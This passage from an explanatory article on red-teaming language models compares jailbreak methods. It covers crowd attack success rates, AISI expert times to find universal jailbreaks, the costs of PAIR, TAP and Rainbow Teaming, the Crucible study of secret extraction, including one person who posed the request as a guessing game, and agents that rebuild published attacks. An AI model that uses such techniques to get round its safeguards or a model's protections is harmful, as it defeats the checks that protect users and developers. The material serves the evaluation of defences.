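Much of the crowd's advantage therefore came from its size and variety. In one scenario, about 0.2% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked. If 1,000 submissions each had an independent 0.2% chance, the probability of at least one success would be about 86%. Sending the same idea 1,000 times doesn't give this benefit, because the attempts tend to fail together.

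### Timing an expert

When every system eventually fails, the time an expert needs to break each one can still distinguish strong defences from weak ones, even though success rates no longer do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its red teamers take to find a universal jailbreak. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they needed 10 minutes for one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects.

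In the first search, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, while the second required developing a new jailbreak. Testing against a good list of known attacks might have exposed the first weakness in minutes, but it would have missed the second. The 40-fold increase is therefore partly due to the expert having to invent an attack instead of looking one up.

The exact ratio is also uncertain because it compares one time with another. Suppose both systems were equally hard to break and discoveries came at random, at a constant rate. The chance that the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first is

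1 ÷ (1 + 42) ≈ 2.3%.

Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but another pair of experts could easily have produced a ratio of 10 or 100. AISI doesn't name the two systems, so we can't tell whether they are successive models from one developer. The seven hours also don't protect a system for long if the expert publishes the attack, since anyone can then copy it until the developer responds.

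AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. Progress was uneven, with some recent systems still failing against simple, widely available jailbreaks and defences outside biology often much weaker. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the effort a developer puts into its safeguards matters more.

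These results cover models released up to October 2025, so they shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026 without new tests.

### What each test finds and costs

The methods produce different things, which makes a direct comparison of their costs difficult.

| Method | What it finds | Cost in the original study |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A prompt for one request | About 24 prompts per success on GPT-4; on Vicuna, 34 seconds and under 3 cents |
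| TAP | A prompt for one request, more often | About 29 prompts per request on GPT-4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | Up to 100 prompts spread over a planned grid | 2,000 rounds of rewriting and judging |
| Reinforcement learning with diversity rewards | A trained attacker that can keep producing prompts | Training on 5,000 goals |
| Search against a defence | Text that beats one defence in one case | Up to 800 attempts, with a typical success after 13 to 110 |
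| Human competition | At least one success in every shared scenario | $20,000 in prizes, plus the participants' time |
| Expert red teaming | A universal jailbreak | 10 minutes to more than seven hours of expert work |

An automated search is cheap enough to repeat for every new version of a model. Expert time costs more per attack, but a universal jailbreak works across a whole domain, while PAIR must be rerun for each request. A developer comparing the two would also need to count the cost of checking answers, which these figures mostly leave out.

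### Is manual work the problem?

The best-known disguises are written by hand, which may be why many of them have stopped working. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a security puzzle platform run by their company, Dreadnode. In many of the puzzles, the user has to extract a secret that a model is set up to protect.

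The researchers counted each person's work on each puzzle as one case. People who used automation solved the puzzle in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand.

That gap doesn't isolate the effect of automation. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and manual sessions eight, so persistence could explain much of it. The labelling rules add to this problem because they initially classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so somebody who gave up after two tries would usually count as a manual failure. People who can write an attack program may also be more skilled. But people had more reason to automate the hardest puzzles, which would make automation look less effective than it is.

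Cases that combined manual and automated work had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for pure automation. Some people probably turned to automation only after failing by hand, so the lower rate may not mean that combining the two is less effective.

Manual solutions were also faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones, partly because people don't usually bother to automate easy puzzles. Two examples show what each approach does well. One person obtained a secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a guessing game. On another puzzle, a program succeeded on attempt 614 after trying small variations that most people would have given up on much earlier. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people look for promising ideas and leave the variations to software.

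Human participants beat the automated search in the study by Nasr and colleagues, which seems to conflict with the Crucible results. But those participants were competing for money and could see how the target responded, and the study pooled their successes, while many Crucible users tried a puzzle a few times and left. Neither study supports the idea that attacks are weak because people write them. A published disguise is a poor test because nobody changes it after it fails and because a list contains so few disguises.

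Maintaining such a list used to take a lot of skilled labour, but AI agents are making it much quicker. Fang and colleagues used them to rebuild 30 published attacks in a total of about 14 hours, or 28 minutes each on average. In their system, Jailbreak Foundry, one agent plans how to reproduce an attack, a second writes the code and a third checks it against the plan. For 22 of the attacks, the agents could consult the original researchers' code. The copies' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, ranging from 16 points below to 20 points above.

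Jailbreak Foundry copies existing attacks, so it can help add new attacks to a test sooner, but it doesn't anticipate the next one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes known attacks easier to misuse. It makes sense for a developer with a limited budget to have agents keep the list of known attacks up to date and have experts work on attacks that nobody has published.
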